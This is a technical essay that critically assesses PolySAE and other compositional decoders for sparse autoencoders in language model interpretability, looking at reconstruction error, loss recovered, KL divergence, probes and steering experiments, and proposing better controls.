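The compositional decoder wins easily on a small dataset but loses after about 30 million tokens, because its code is two bits longer per token, an artefact of the coding scheme. If the friend knows that each token has one adjective and one noun, the compositional code also shrinks to 13.3 bits, and the compositional decoder wins at every dataset size. Under the original scheme, if only 300 of the 10,000 pairs ever occur, the additive dictionary needs 300 latents and 8.2 bits per token, and it wins after about 17,000 tokens. The result therefore depends on the coding scheme as well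 as on the number of combinations that occur.

The decoder term is very small for real tools. PolySAE's 688,130 additional parameters on GPT-2 Small take about 5.5 million bits, or 0.018 bits for each of the 300 million training tokens. One active latent takes about 21 bits, so PolySAE would offset its extra parameters if it used one fewer active latent every 1,100 tokens or so at the same error. I think description length is a good way to trade off L0 against dictionary size, but with this much data it hardly penalises a flexible decoder.

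Description length corrects a bias in L0. Suppose an additive dictionary can represent two features with two latents. If it uses a third latent for tokens that contain both features, the error stays the same and L0 always falls, because one latent is active on those tokens instead of two. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the description gets shorter only if the features occur together often enough. For example, if each feature occurs independently on 10% of tokens, the third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. Ranking tools by L0 and error alone thus encourages dedicated latents for combinations, which compositional decoders are supposed to make unnecessary.

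Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an explanation is interpretable only if a person can understand each latent separately and add up the results, since nobody can keep track of all the pairs in a large dictionary. Most compositional decoders would fail this requirement. It is reasonable for a tool meant for human readers, but it concerns readability, not faithfulness. If the model does combine its features, an explanation that treats them separately will be wrong even if it is readable.

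### PolySAE's reconstruction error

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. TopK keeps the 64 largest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The table lists the ordinary SAE's MSE first and the PolySAE's second.

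| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 1.58 / 1.68 | 1.69 / 1.64 |

PolySAE's reconstruction error is higher in seven settings, lower in three and equal in two. Koromilas and colleagues describe the errors as comparable, which seems fair, and base their argument for PolySAE on other measures. Most of the differences are between 2% and 6%. The exception is Pythia-410M, where the errors are rounded to 0.03 and 0.04, so the unrounded values could be almost equal or differ by as much as 80%.

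PolySAE and the ordinary SAE had closely matched budgets. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same number of tokens (300 million for GPT-2 Small, 500 million for the other models), and PolySAE's decoder was only slightly larger. It is less clear whether they were equally well tuned. Both used the same learning rate, which may suit one better than the other. Koromilas and colleagues call PolySAE's number of squared sums "empirically optimal", so they presumably tried several values of this setting, which an ordinary SAE doesn't have.

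The best possible PolySAE should never do worse than the best additive dictionary on its training data, because its decoder includes the additive one as a special case. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the worse results on held-out text, because PolySAE has so few interaction weights and trains on hundreds of millions of tokens. More likely, training didn't find the best PolySAE. The weights on its interaction terms (the λs) don't start at zero, so training begins away from an additive dictionary, and the adjustment of U after every step may slow training.

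Koromilas and colleagues' own ablations on GPT-2 Small support the same conclusion. A polynomial decoder with 37.7 million parameters had an error of 0.58. Reducing the decoder to 13.3 million parameters lowered the error to 0.53, and forcing the columns of U to be perpendicular then raised it to 0.55. The ordinary TopK SAE had a lower error than all three, at 0.52.

I think we can conclude little about the models from this. Suppose the interaction terms lower the best achievable error by some amount g, while the difficulty of training raises the actual error by c. The table only shows c − g. For TopK on GPT-2 Small this is 0.03, so c is at least 0.03, and g could be zero or large. The result doesn't show that activations are additive, but it does rule out reconstruction error as an argument for PolySAE in these settings. It also shows that a comparison of this kind can't detect a benefit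 smaller than the noise from training.

PolySAE never wins with TopK or BatchTopK, but it always wins or ties with Matryoshka. Perhaps interaction terms help most when latents are scarce, as they are in the smallest nested parts of a Matryoshka dictionary. This is a guess, and with only one number per setting, the pattern could also be due to chance.

A cleaner experiment would start both tools from the same trained additive dictionary, with PolySAE's λs at zero, and train both for the same number of further tokens. Both would start with the same error, so any lead PolySAE gained would have to come from the new terms (including the squares of single latents). Comparing the tools by description length would also require them to have the same error, since, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Sparse but Wrong*, the measure is only useful for choosing between tools that reconstruct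 about equally well. Koromilas and colleagues, however, fixed L0 and let the error vary.

### Lower error, worse features

Even clearly lower reconstruction error might not mean better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy dataset from 50 known, orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. They then set L0 to 5 and compared a trained SAE with one built from the true features. The trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the one built from the true features.

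The trained SAE achieved its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features. To see why mixing lowers the error, suppose a feature f₂ is present on a fifth of the tokens that have another feature f₁, and nowhere else. Both have strength 1, and only one latent may be active. A latent that points exactly along f₁ makes no error when f₁ is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.20. Tilting it towards f₂ by an angle θ raises the error when f₁ is alone to sin²θ and lowers the error when both are present to 1 − sin 2θ. For a small tilt, the increase is proportional to θ² and the decrease to θ, so some tilt always lowers the average error. The best angle here is about 13°, which reduces the average error to 0.15, but the latent then represents neither feature cleanly.

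Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this. When L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training that starts from the right answer moves away from it. Negative correlations cause the same problem. A latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, because the two rarely occur together.

This probably matters for PolySAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAE latents were best at picking out known concepts at an L0 of around 200, and that most published SAEs have an L0 that is too low. Koromilas and colleagues used an L0 of 64. The layers and dictionary sizes differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the low L0 may well have pushed both of their tools toward mixing features. In that case, we couldn't tell from reconstruction error which tool has the better latents.

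Interaction terms can also reduce reconstruction error without reflecting the model's computation. Suppose a model simply adds up three features, "star", "coffee" and "brand", and that "brand" is usually present when the other two are. An additive dictionary needs a third latent to represent "brand". A compositional decoder can omit that latent and use the product of "star" and "coffee" to approximate the usual contribution of "brand". It would then have lower error than the additive dictionary at a low L0, even though the model computes no interaction between the features.

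Richer encoders can also improve reconstruction without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, on *SynthSAEBench*, a dataset of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions that combine only by addition. These SAEs reconstructed the data better than standard SAEs but didn't learn the true features, apparently because they exploited small overlaps between feature directions. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but reconstructed the data poorly. The absolute level of error can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several kinds of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance in artificial data while recovering almost none of the features.

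### The error that remains

A different approach is to look at what additive dictionaries miss. If models combine features, the combinations might show up in the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector x − x̂ for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted the matrix W that best predicts this vector from the activation itself, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. This splits the error into two parts:

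linear part = Wx
nonlinear part = (x − x̂) − Wx

The linear part of the error plausibly comes from features the SAE has no latent for, since their contributions end up in the error and a linear map can often predict them from x. Across SAEs, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so it wasn't just correcting reconstructions that were too short. If it had been, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as x.

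In the middle layers of the Gemma models, making the SAE wider at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part about the same size. Engels and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

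Engels and colleagues think most of this part of the activation, which no additive dictionary seems to learn, is error that the SAE itself introduces by getting the values or directions of its latents slightly wrong. They also raise the possibility that it contains nonlinear transformations of features, which could be a sign of composition. But an encoder is a nonlinear function, so its mistakes are usually nonlinear too. If an encoder ignores values below 0.2, for example, a feature at strength 0.1 leaves an error of 0.1, and the same feature at strength 1 leaves none. No matrix can predict that error from the activation, even though there is only one feature and so no composition.

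Engels and colleagues tested this explanation on data they knew to be additive, by treating an SAE's reconstructions as activations and running them through the SAE again. When they added noise to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes, the estimated nonlinear part grew with the noise (a correlation of 0.90). When they added noise to the input to imitate structure that no sparse dictionary can capture, the estimate changed little (a correlation of 0.14).

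*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such mistakes are unavoidable for an encoder with one linear step and one simple nonlinearity, like that of a standard SAE. The proof considers sparse features that simply add, in a space with fewer dimensions than features. Such an encoder can't recover all the features, even when the space has enough dimensions for a good algorithm to recover them perfectly.

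Engels and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that the encoder causes the error. When they replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. However, the search used the same decoder and L0, so it would not have corrected errors in the decoder vectors.

More fundamentally, the split tests for the wrong kind of nonlinearity. It separates error that is linear in the *activation* from error that isn't, whereas composition is nonlinear in the *latents*. In the Starbucks example, the additive dictionary's error is (0, 0, 1), which a matrix can produce exactly by copying the third entry of the activation (1, 1, 1). The split would therefore put this textbook case of composition in the linear part, with the features that the SAE hasn't learned yet.

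So the size of the nonlinear part isn't evidence for or against composition. Predicting the error from the latents, with and without their products, would be more informative. Claflin's first experiment on OpenLLaMA-3B came close to this, and the part without products accounted for nearly all of the correction.

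## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Two reconstructions with the same error can affect a model very differently, because later layers may depend heavily on some directions in the activation and not on others. To test this, researchers run the model on ordinary text up to some layer, replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers as usual. Then they compare the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified model. For a transcoder, they replace the MLP's output instead. The same test works for role and filler models. Most experiments replace every token's activation but only at one layer, since errors build up when a tool such as a cross-layer transcoder replaces several layers at once.

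### Loss recovered

The usual score starts from the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 10 to about 1 in 22,000. Researchers measure the loss with the original activations (L_orig), with the reconstructions (L_rec), and with all activations at that layer set to zero (L_zero). Then

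loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a tool that always outputs zeros scores 0. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used this formula to compare SAEs trained on medical text with general-purpose SAEs of the same size. On medical text, the specialised SAEs recovered more of the loss in Google's Gemma 2 models and explained 15–20% more variance. Both kinds of SAE were additive, so a tool can improve this score without interaction terms.

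The zero baseline makes every tool's score look better than it should. In the residual stream, an activation carries everything that earlier layers have computed for a token, including which word it is. Zeroing the activations can make the predictions about as bad as guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8. Suppose the original loss is 3 and the zeroed loss is 10. A reconstruction that doubles the loss to 6 still scores 0.57, even though it cuts the typical probability of the right token from 5% to 0.25%.

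OpenAI's researchers have used a stricter scale, the amount of training compute needed to produce a model with the same loss. When they inserted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) computes the score as 1 minus the ratio of the added loss to the original loss, so 0 means the loss has doubled. A reconstruction that raises the loss from 3 to 3.217 scores 0.969 against the zero baseline and 0.928 on this scale. Scores against the zero baseline also depend on where in the network the tool is applied, because zeroing one MLP usually raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream. If zeroing an MLP raises the loss only from 3 to 3.2, an MLP tool that adds 0.02 to the loss scores 0.90, while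 a residual-stream tool that adds the same 0.02 scores 0.997.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the change in loss itself, without the baseline. For its SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's loss. SAEs on the residual stream and the MLPs explained a substantial share of the variance throughout, but they raised the loss much more in layers 2–4 than in the first two layers.

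### What average loss hides

KL divergence compares the whole set of predictions instead of only the probability of the right token. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability after the substitution, then

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, points out that loss recovered can look perfect when most of the predictions have changed. Suppose the model gives 50% to "coffee", 40% to "tea" and 10% to "water", and the substitution changes this to 50%, 10% and 40%. If the next word is "coffee", the loss is 0.69 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

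Averaging the loss over a text can also hide damage. If the model gives 40% to the right token at two positions, and the substitution changes this to 20% at one and 80% at the other, the average loss stays at 0.92. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel out when it is averaged.

The average rise in loss equals the average KL divergence on text sampled from the original model's predictions. The two can differ on human text because the model is sometimes wrong. A reconstruction that happens to correct the model's mistakes has a lower loss but a higher KL divergence than a faithful one, which would repeat them. KL divergence may be too strict for some purposes, since it also counts small shifts among unlikely tokens that nobody needs to explain.

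### PolySAE's loss recovered

Koromilas and colleagues put reconstructions from PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs back into the same four models they had used to compare reconstruction error. Their code builds on SAELens, a library whose recovery score uses the zero baseline. The table lists loss recovered for the ordinary SAE first and for PolySAE second.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
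| GPT-2 Small | 0.993 / 0.993 | 0.993 / 0.993 | 0.992 / 0.992 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 / 0.970 | 0.973 / 0.971 | 0.969 / 0.972 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.971 / 0.973 | 0.975 / 0.974 | 0.970 / 0.973 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.988 / 0.987 | 0.988 / 0.987 | 0.987 / 0.987 |

PolySAE scores higher in three settings, lower in five and the same in four. No difference is larger than 0.003, and the average difference is 0.0002 in PolySAE's favour.

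A difference of 0.003 is less trivial than it sounds, because both tools already score close to 1. For the Matryoshka result on Pythia-410M, suppose again that the original loss is 3 and the zeroed loss is 10. The ordinary SAE scores 0.969, so it leaves 3.1% of the 7 units between them as damage, or 0.217. PolySAE scores 0.972 and leaves 0.196, which is roughly a tenth less damage. The assumed losses don't affect this fraction, but the scores are rounded to three decimals, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 7% to 13%.

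By the same arithmetic, PolySAE does about 8% more damage with TopK on Gemma-2-2B, where its score falls from 0.988 to 0.987. Each setting has only one score, so it's hard to know whether differences of this size exceed the variation between training runs.

Koromilas and colleagues conclude that PolySAE's small differences in reconstruction error do not harm the model's behaviour. The scores are too coarse to establish this for GPT-2 Small, where PolySAE's reconstruction error with TopK was about 6% higher. If the added loss also rose by 6%, the score would fall from 0.9930 to 0.9926, and both round to 0.993. Reporting the added loss or the KL divergence to a few more digits would show whether the model's behaviour is harmed.

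So far, the substitution test gives little reason to prefer either decoder. PolySAE could have had a clear advantage if additive dictionaries were missing combinations that later layers depend on. Additive dictionaries may still be missing some, since PolySAE might fail to capture them if it trains poorly or has the wrong kind of interaction term.

### Mixture of Decoders

Another tool that multiplies does much better than its additive alternatives. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaces an MLP with a *Mixture of Decoders* (MxD). The MLP in GPT-2 Small turns its input into 3,072 hidden values, and a decoder matrix turns those into the output. A transcoder computes many more hidden values and keeps only the K largest. An MxD keeps all the values in a list z of the original length, and instead applies sparsity to its thousands of decoders,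 called *experts*. A gate computes a weight for each expert from the MLP's input and sets all but the K largest weights to zero. The MxD then adds up the weighted outputs of the remaining experts.

Thousands of complete decoder matrices would need far too many parameters. The experts therefore share one matrix D, and each expert has only a vector c of its own, which rescales the entries of the shared output:

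output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ∗ Dᵀz

Here the a's are the experts' weights and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose Dᵀz is (2, 3) and two experts are active. The first has weight 1 and vector (1, 0.5), and the second has weight 0.5 and vector (0, 2). The scaling vector is then (1, 1.5), and the output is (2, 4.5).

This design lets even a single expert produce outputs in any direction. A transcoder with 32 active latents can only add up 32 fixed vectors, so its output on a given token is confined to 32 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

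Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers, including transcoders and MxDs, for GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B. They matched the number of parameters, so on GPT-2 Small a transcoder with 24,576 latents and an MxD with 21,490 experts both have 37.7 million. At every level of sparsity, the model's loss was lower with an MxD than with a transcoder, and the loss with an MxD hardly changed as K fell. MxDs also beat skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output and have slightly more parameters. At the smallest K, the MxDs' normalised reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoders'.

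They also had Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small generate 32 tokens from the first four words of each of 512 texts, with and without the replacement. The models reproduced their original continuations far more often with MxDs than with the other tools. This test is demanding because one different token can change everything after it.

Oldfield and colleagues regard a similar next-token loss as "some evidence" that the parts of an MxD together imitate the original layer faithfully. That's reasonable for the layer as a whole, but the loss is much weaker evidence about the experts, which are the parts people are supposed to interpret.

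The reason is that the list z isn't sparse. It has the same length and activation function as the hidden layer of the original MLP, so an MxD whose scaling vector was always all ones could copy the MLP exactly. One expert that stayed on at a constant weight would be enough to produce that vector. Oldfield and colleagues found that MxDs learn a shared expert, which is active across tokens and performs a common transformation, while the other K − 1 specialise. This could explain why the loss barely depends on K.

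Varying K at random during training removed the shared expert with little effect on the error. So an MxD doesn't need an expert that is always on, but it still has all of z. Two further experiments suggest that z accounts for much of the advantage. On Llama-3.2-3B, giving the MxD the same kind of hidden layer as the original model reduced its error almost tenfold compared with simpler kinds. Restricting the experts to low-rank matrices, which limits the directions of their outputs, made the MxD worse, but it still preserved the model's loss far better than a transcoder did. Switching off the specialised experts and measuring the rise in loss would show more directly how much they contribute.

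MxDs also don't multiply interpretable features by one another. For a given z, the output is a sum over the experts, and each product is between a sparse expert weight and an entry of a dense vector. Their lower loss is therefore not evidence that features such as "star" and "coffee" combine.

### How harmful SAE errors are

SAE errors can change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size, so a better decoder may have something to fix. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small with 2 million tokens, comparing each SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

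Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions are often too short, but correcting their length did not close the gap. Errors building up across a text could not fully explain it either, since the residual-stream reconstructions were still more than twice as harmful when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random error, but others did far more, and Gurnee found no obvious pattern in the tokens with the worst errors.

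A random direction is a poor comparison because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Most of a random error's length lies in directions in which activations vary little, and later layers may hardly respond to those. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. At layer 6, these errors did nearly as much harm as SAE errors of the same size. In other layers, the two kinds of error were generally closer in effect than in Gurnee's comparison, but how close varied considerably. Using the difference between two real activations gave similar results.

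SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as a realistic change to the activation. If so, they are not unusually destructive, but they do fall in directions that affect the model's output. One plausible cause is that an SAE leaves out whole features. For example, an SAE without a latent for the Starbucks brand would change the predictions whether the model had combined "star" with "coffee" or stored the brand separately.

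Engels and colleagues divided the SAE error into a part they could predict with a linear map and a nonlinear part they could not. When they intervened on each part during the model's run, the loss rose roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part hardly shrank in wider SAEs, so widening an additive dictionary may leave some of the increase in loss, whatever its cause.

Another test is whether a sum of latents behaves like a real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents and compared how the model responded to them and to real ones. Real activations sit on plateaus, where a small change in any direction has little effect on the output, but the artificial ones did not. Choosing latents with realistic statistics and geometry made the artificial activations more similar to real ones but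 did not produce plateaus.

So a real activation is more than an arbitrary collection of latents. Such a collection might lack interactions between features, or it might break rules about which features occur together. Those rules are compatible with an additive decoder. Slightly wrong latent directions could also disrupt the plateaus.

### Same predictions, different mechanism

Later layers receive only the reconstruction x̂, so two tools that produce the same x̂ get the same score even if they divide it into different parts. A tool that copied the activation's 768 numbers would score exactly 1 without explaining anything.

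An SAE describes only a state, whereas a replacement for part of the computation has to produce the right output through its own mechanism. That mechanism can differ from the model's, as experiments on *weight-sparse* models show. Gao and others at OpenAI trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero. They then pruned the models, deleting as many units as possible while keeping the loss on one narrow task low. The remaining units form a *circuit*, and in these models the circuits were small and easy to read. In a replication, the circuits were also small and readable, but they often worked differently from the models they came from.

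In one task, the model reads a short clause about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". An attention head in the original model moves information from the name to the last token by attending strongly to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answers because its remaining units respond almost only to names, so the name's gender reaches the last token anyway. Anyone reading this circuit would miss the step in which the original model picks out the name.

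Pruning also found circuits for a nonsense version of this task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" female ones. A circuit of about 30 units got more than 95% of cases right. On the real task, about 10 units were enough for a similar loss. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule. Deleting units can create new behaviour, because the pruning method can choose deletions whose side effects add up to the desired output.

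The most worrying result came from prompts with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders were the same, so they had used the second rule.

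PolySAEs and MxDs are less exposed to this problem than pruned circuits because they learn to match activations on a wide range of text, whereas pruning minimises the loss on a narrow task. But a high loss-recovered score on ordinary text can't rule out a similar mismatch, which may appear only on text that combines features in unfamiliar ways.

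## Testing whether the model uses the combined terms

PolySAE reconstructs activations about as accurately as an ordinary SAE and preserves the model's predictions about equally well, so neither result is a reason to add interaction terms. Koromilas and colleagues instead argue that PolySAE's latents separate known categories better, its interaction strengths are only weakly related to how often two latents occur together, a language model judged thousands of the pairs meaningful, and its decoder directions steered GPT-2 Small more effectively. These results could all hold even if the model's later layers did not use the interaction terms, because none of the experiments changes those terms and measures the effect on the model's output.

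### Probes and class distances

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. Koromilas and colleagues used probes to test whether a single latent could identify the language of a text, the topic of a news story or the profession in a biography, among other things. For each category, they trained a probe on only the latent whose average value differed most between texts in that category and other texts. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of the category's texts that it finds.

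With a classifier that could use only one latent, PolySAE had a higher mean F1 than the ordinary SAE in all twelve combinations of model and sparsity method. Its lead averaged 8.3 percentage points and ranged from 0.7 (TopK on Gemma-2-2B) to 12.3 (BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia-410M). When the classifier could use five latents, the average lead shrank to about 5.5 points, and the ordinary SAE scored higher with TopK on Gemma-2-2B, 84.6 to 77.6. So part of PolySAE's lead with one latent comes from ordinary SAEs spreading a category over several latents. Concentrating a category in one latent still helps anyone who wants to read the latents one at a time.

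The probes use only the latents, which come from the encoder. The interaction terms are in the decoder, so they can affect a probe only by changing what the encoder learns in training. But PolySAE's training also differs from an ordinary SAE's in other ways. For example, it keeps the columns of the matrix U perpendicular, and in an ablation on GPT-2 Small this constraint alone raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9. A useful control would train the same decoder with both λs fixed at zero, which removes the interactions and keeps everything else. If the control model also scored about 78, the interactions would not explain the improvement.

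A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small to preserve both the activations and what linear probes can read from them. These SAEs distorted the probes' predictions 10.6–11.4% less than ordinary SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. Deshpande then put the reconstructions back into the model and tested it on *indirect object identification* (IOI), where it has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the probe-preserving SAEs than with the ordinary ones. In a similar comparison on Pythia-160M, the probe-preserving SAEs also did slightly worse on probes limited to five latents.

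Koromilas and colleagues also measured the *Wasserstein distance* between classes, which is the average amount a latent's values on one class would have to shift to match its values on the other. PolySAE's distances were roughly 2 to 10 times larger. However, the distance depends on the latent's scale. If we double an SAE latent and halve its decoder vector, the reconstruction stays the same and a refitted probe does equally well, but the distance doubles.

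The constraint on U may well change these units. On GPT-2 Small, U has 16,384 rows, one per latent, and 768 columns of length one, so a typical row has a length of about 0.22. Unless C₁ compensates, a PolySAE latent has to be about 4.6 times as large as an SAE latent with a unit-length decoder vector to contribute the same amount. That could account for much of the reported difference.

Larger distances don't always mean better separation either. With TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the distance for Amazon review sentiment rose from 0.0044 to 0.0105, while F1 fell from 71.8 to 64.5. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation first would make the distances comparable.

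### Which pairs interact

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether interaction terms merely record which latents often occur together, in which case frequent pairs should have strong interactions. Using GPT-2 Small and a million web texts, they counted the tokens on which both latents in a pair were active and compared this count with the length of the pair's interaction vector. The correlation was only 0.06. The ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance of the two latents instead and found a correlation of 0.82. They conclude that the interactions capture structure largely independent of surface statistics.

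The correlation of 0.06 is weak evidence for this conclusion, because random weights would probably give a value near zero too. An untrained U and C₂ assign every pair an interaction strength without using any text, so there is no reason for these strengths to follow the counts. A low correlation therefore rules out the explanation that the interactions just follow the counts, but it doesn't distinguish learned composition from noise. It would be easy to compute the same correlation before training, and to check whether two PolySAEs trained from different starting points give strong interactions to the same combinations of concepts.

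The 0.82 is a poor comparison because covariance depends partly on how often two latents are active together. If two latents are each active on 5% of tokens, always at strength 2, their covariance is 0.03 when they are active together on 1% of tokens (0.01 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.07 when they are active together on 2%. A fairer comparison would use covariance for both tools, or weights for both.

Koromilas and colleagues highlight pairs of features that interact strongly but rarely occur together. These might be real but rare compounds. But a rare pair has little influence on training, so the strength of its interaction may mostly be a side effect of fitting more common pairs with the same 64 squared sums.

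The published examples don't show whether the model uses the combined terms. In the Starbucks example, the sentence before the company's name is about beer with a shot of espresso, so the "coffee" latent may be active because of the topic and the "star" latent because of the spelling. Together they would describe the token sensibly, but they would not show that the model combined a star with coffee.

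GPT-4o-mini scored 8,550 pairs (12%) above 0.9, and Koromilas and colleagues count these as compositional concepts on top of the dictionary. Interpreting that number requires knowing how often GPT-4o-mini gives such scores to pairs with negligible interaction weights.

As a control, one could score pairs that occur together as often as the strongly interacting pairs but barely interact. If 12% of the control pairs also scored above 0.9, we would learn nothing about the interactions from the scores. If only 2% did, strongly interacting pairs would be about six times as likely as control pairs to be rated meaningful. To test the interaction vector itself, one could show the judge the words that the vector makes more likely and ask it to pick the right pair from several.

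### Steering with two directions

The steering experiment comes closest to a causal test. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 compounds from their examples and wrote 12 neutral prompts for each. While GPT-2 Small generated text, they added a multiple of the sum of the two latents' own decoder vectors, dᵢ + dⱼ, to the activation at every token. They measured how highly the model ranked the target word.

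Steering with PolySAE's vectors raised the target's rank on 230 prompts and lowered it on 3. Averaged over prompts, PolySAE did better than no steering on all 27 compounds and better than the ordinary SAE on 21. On a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" vectors produced "Keystone XL". The SAE's vectors produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", and the unsteered model wrote about the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

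The vector dᵢ + dⱼ doesn't include the interaction vector cᵢⱼ. An additive dictionary adds decoder directions in the same way, so the experiment compares two sets of first-order directions and doesn't test the interactions. The comparison may favour PolySAE somewhat, because the compounds came from PolySAE's examples. It also requires steering vectors of equal length, since a vector that is too short would leave the text unchanged, as the SAE's vectors did in several of the published examples.

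Training with interactions may still improve the first-order directions. An additive dictionary without a Starbucks latent can lower its error by tilting the "coffee" vector towards the brand, much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs mixed correlated features. PolySAE can represent the brand in the interaction vector instead, without tilting "coffee". Koromilas and colleagues similarly suggest that the higher-order terms capture variation from context that would otherwise fragment the latents. If they are right, PolySAE would be useful even to someone who discarded the interaction terms after training.

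One of their measurements fits this explanation less well. They estimated each compound's direction in the model by subtracting the average activation over 20 sentences without the compound from the average over 20 sentences with it. The cosine similarity between this direction and dᵢ + dⱼ was 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the SAE. PolySAE was closer on 11 compounds and the SAE on 2, with 14 ties.

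If the distinctive part of a compound had moved into the interaction vector, the sum of the other two vectors should match the compound less well. In the Starbucks example, (1, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.82 with (1, 1, 1), and adding the interaction vector (0, 0, 1) raises the cosine to 1. Computing the same cosines for dᵢ + dⱼ + cᵢⱼ, and steering with that vector, would test the interactions themselves and take little extra work.

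### Deleting and injecting the interaction term

Even if PolySAE is right that an activation contains something extra when two features occur together, later layers might not use it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports a likely example. In LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, linear probes could detect whether exactly one of two unrelated properties was present, such as a statement starting with "Alice" and containing the word "not". This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the two properties. If a and b are 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, their XOR is a + b − 2ab, so an accurate linear probe needs the activation to contain something like the product ab.

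The model has no obvious use for that product. One commenter suggested that XORs are a by-product of the two features sharing attention heads and neurons, which makes the model represent each feature slightly differently when the other is present. The effect may also vary between models. Another commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model and got at most 75% accuracy, which a probe that only detected whether at least one feature was present would reach anyway. If such by-products are common, a decoder with products could describe the activations correctly without revealing much about the computation.

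Deleting PolySAE's interaction term would help to separate these cases. One would subtract the term from the original activation x, run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions. Using x instead of the reconstruction x̂ keeps PolySAE's other errors out of the result. As a control, one would subtract another token's interaction term, rescaled to the same length. If the control produces as large a divergence, the model is sensitive to any change of that size, and the token's own interaction term has no special role.

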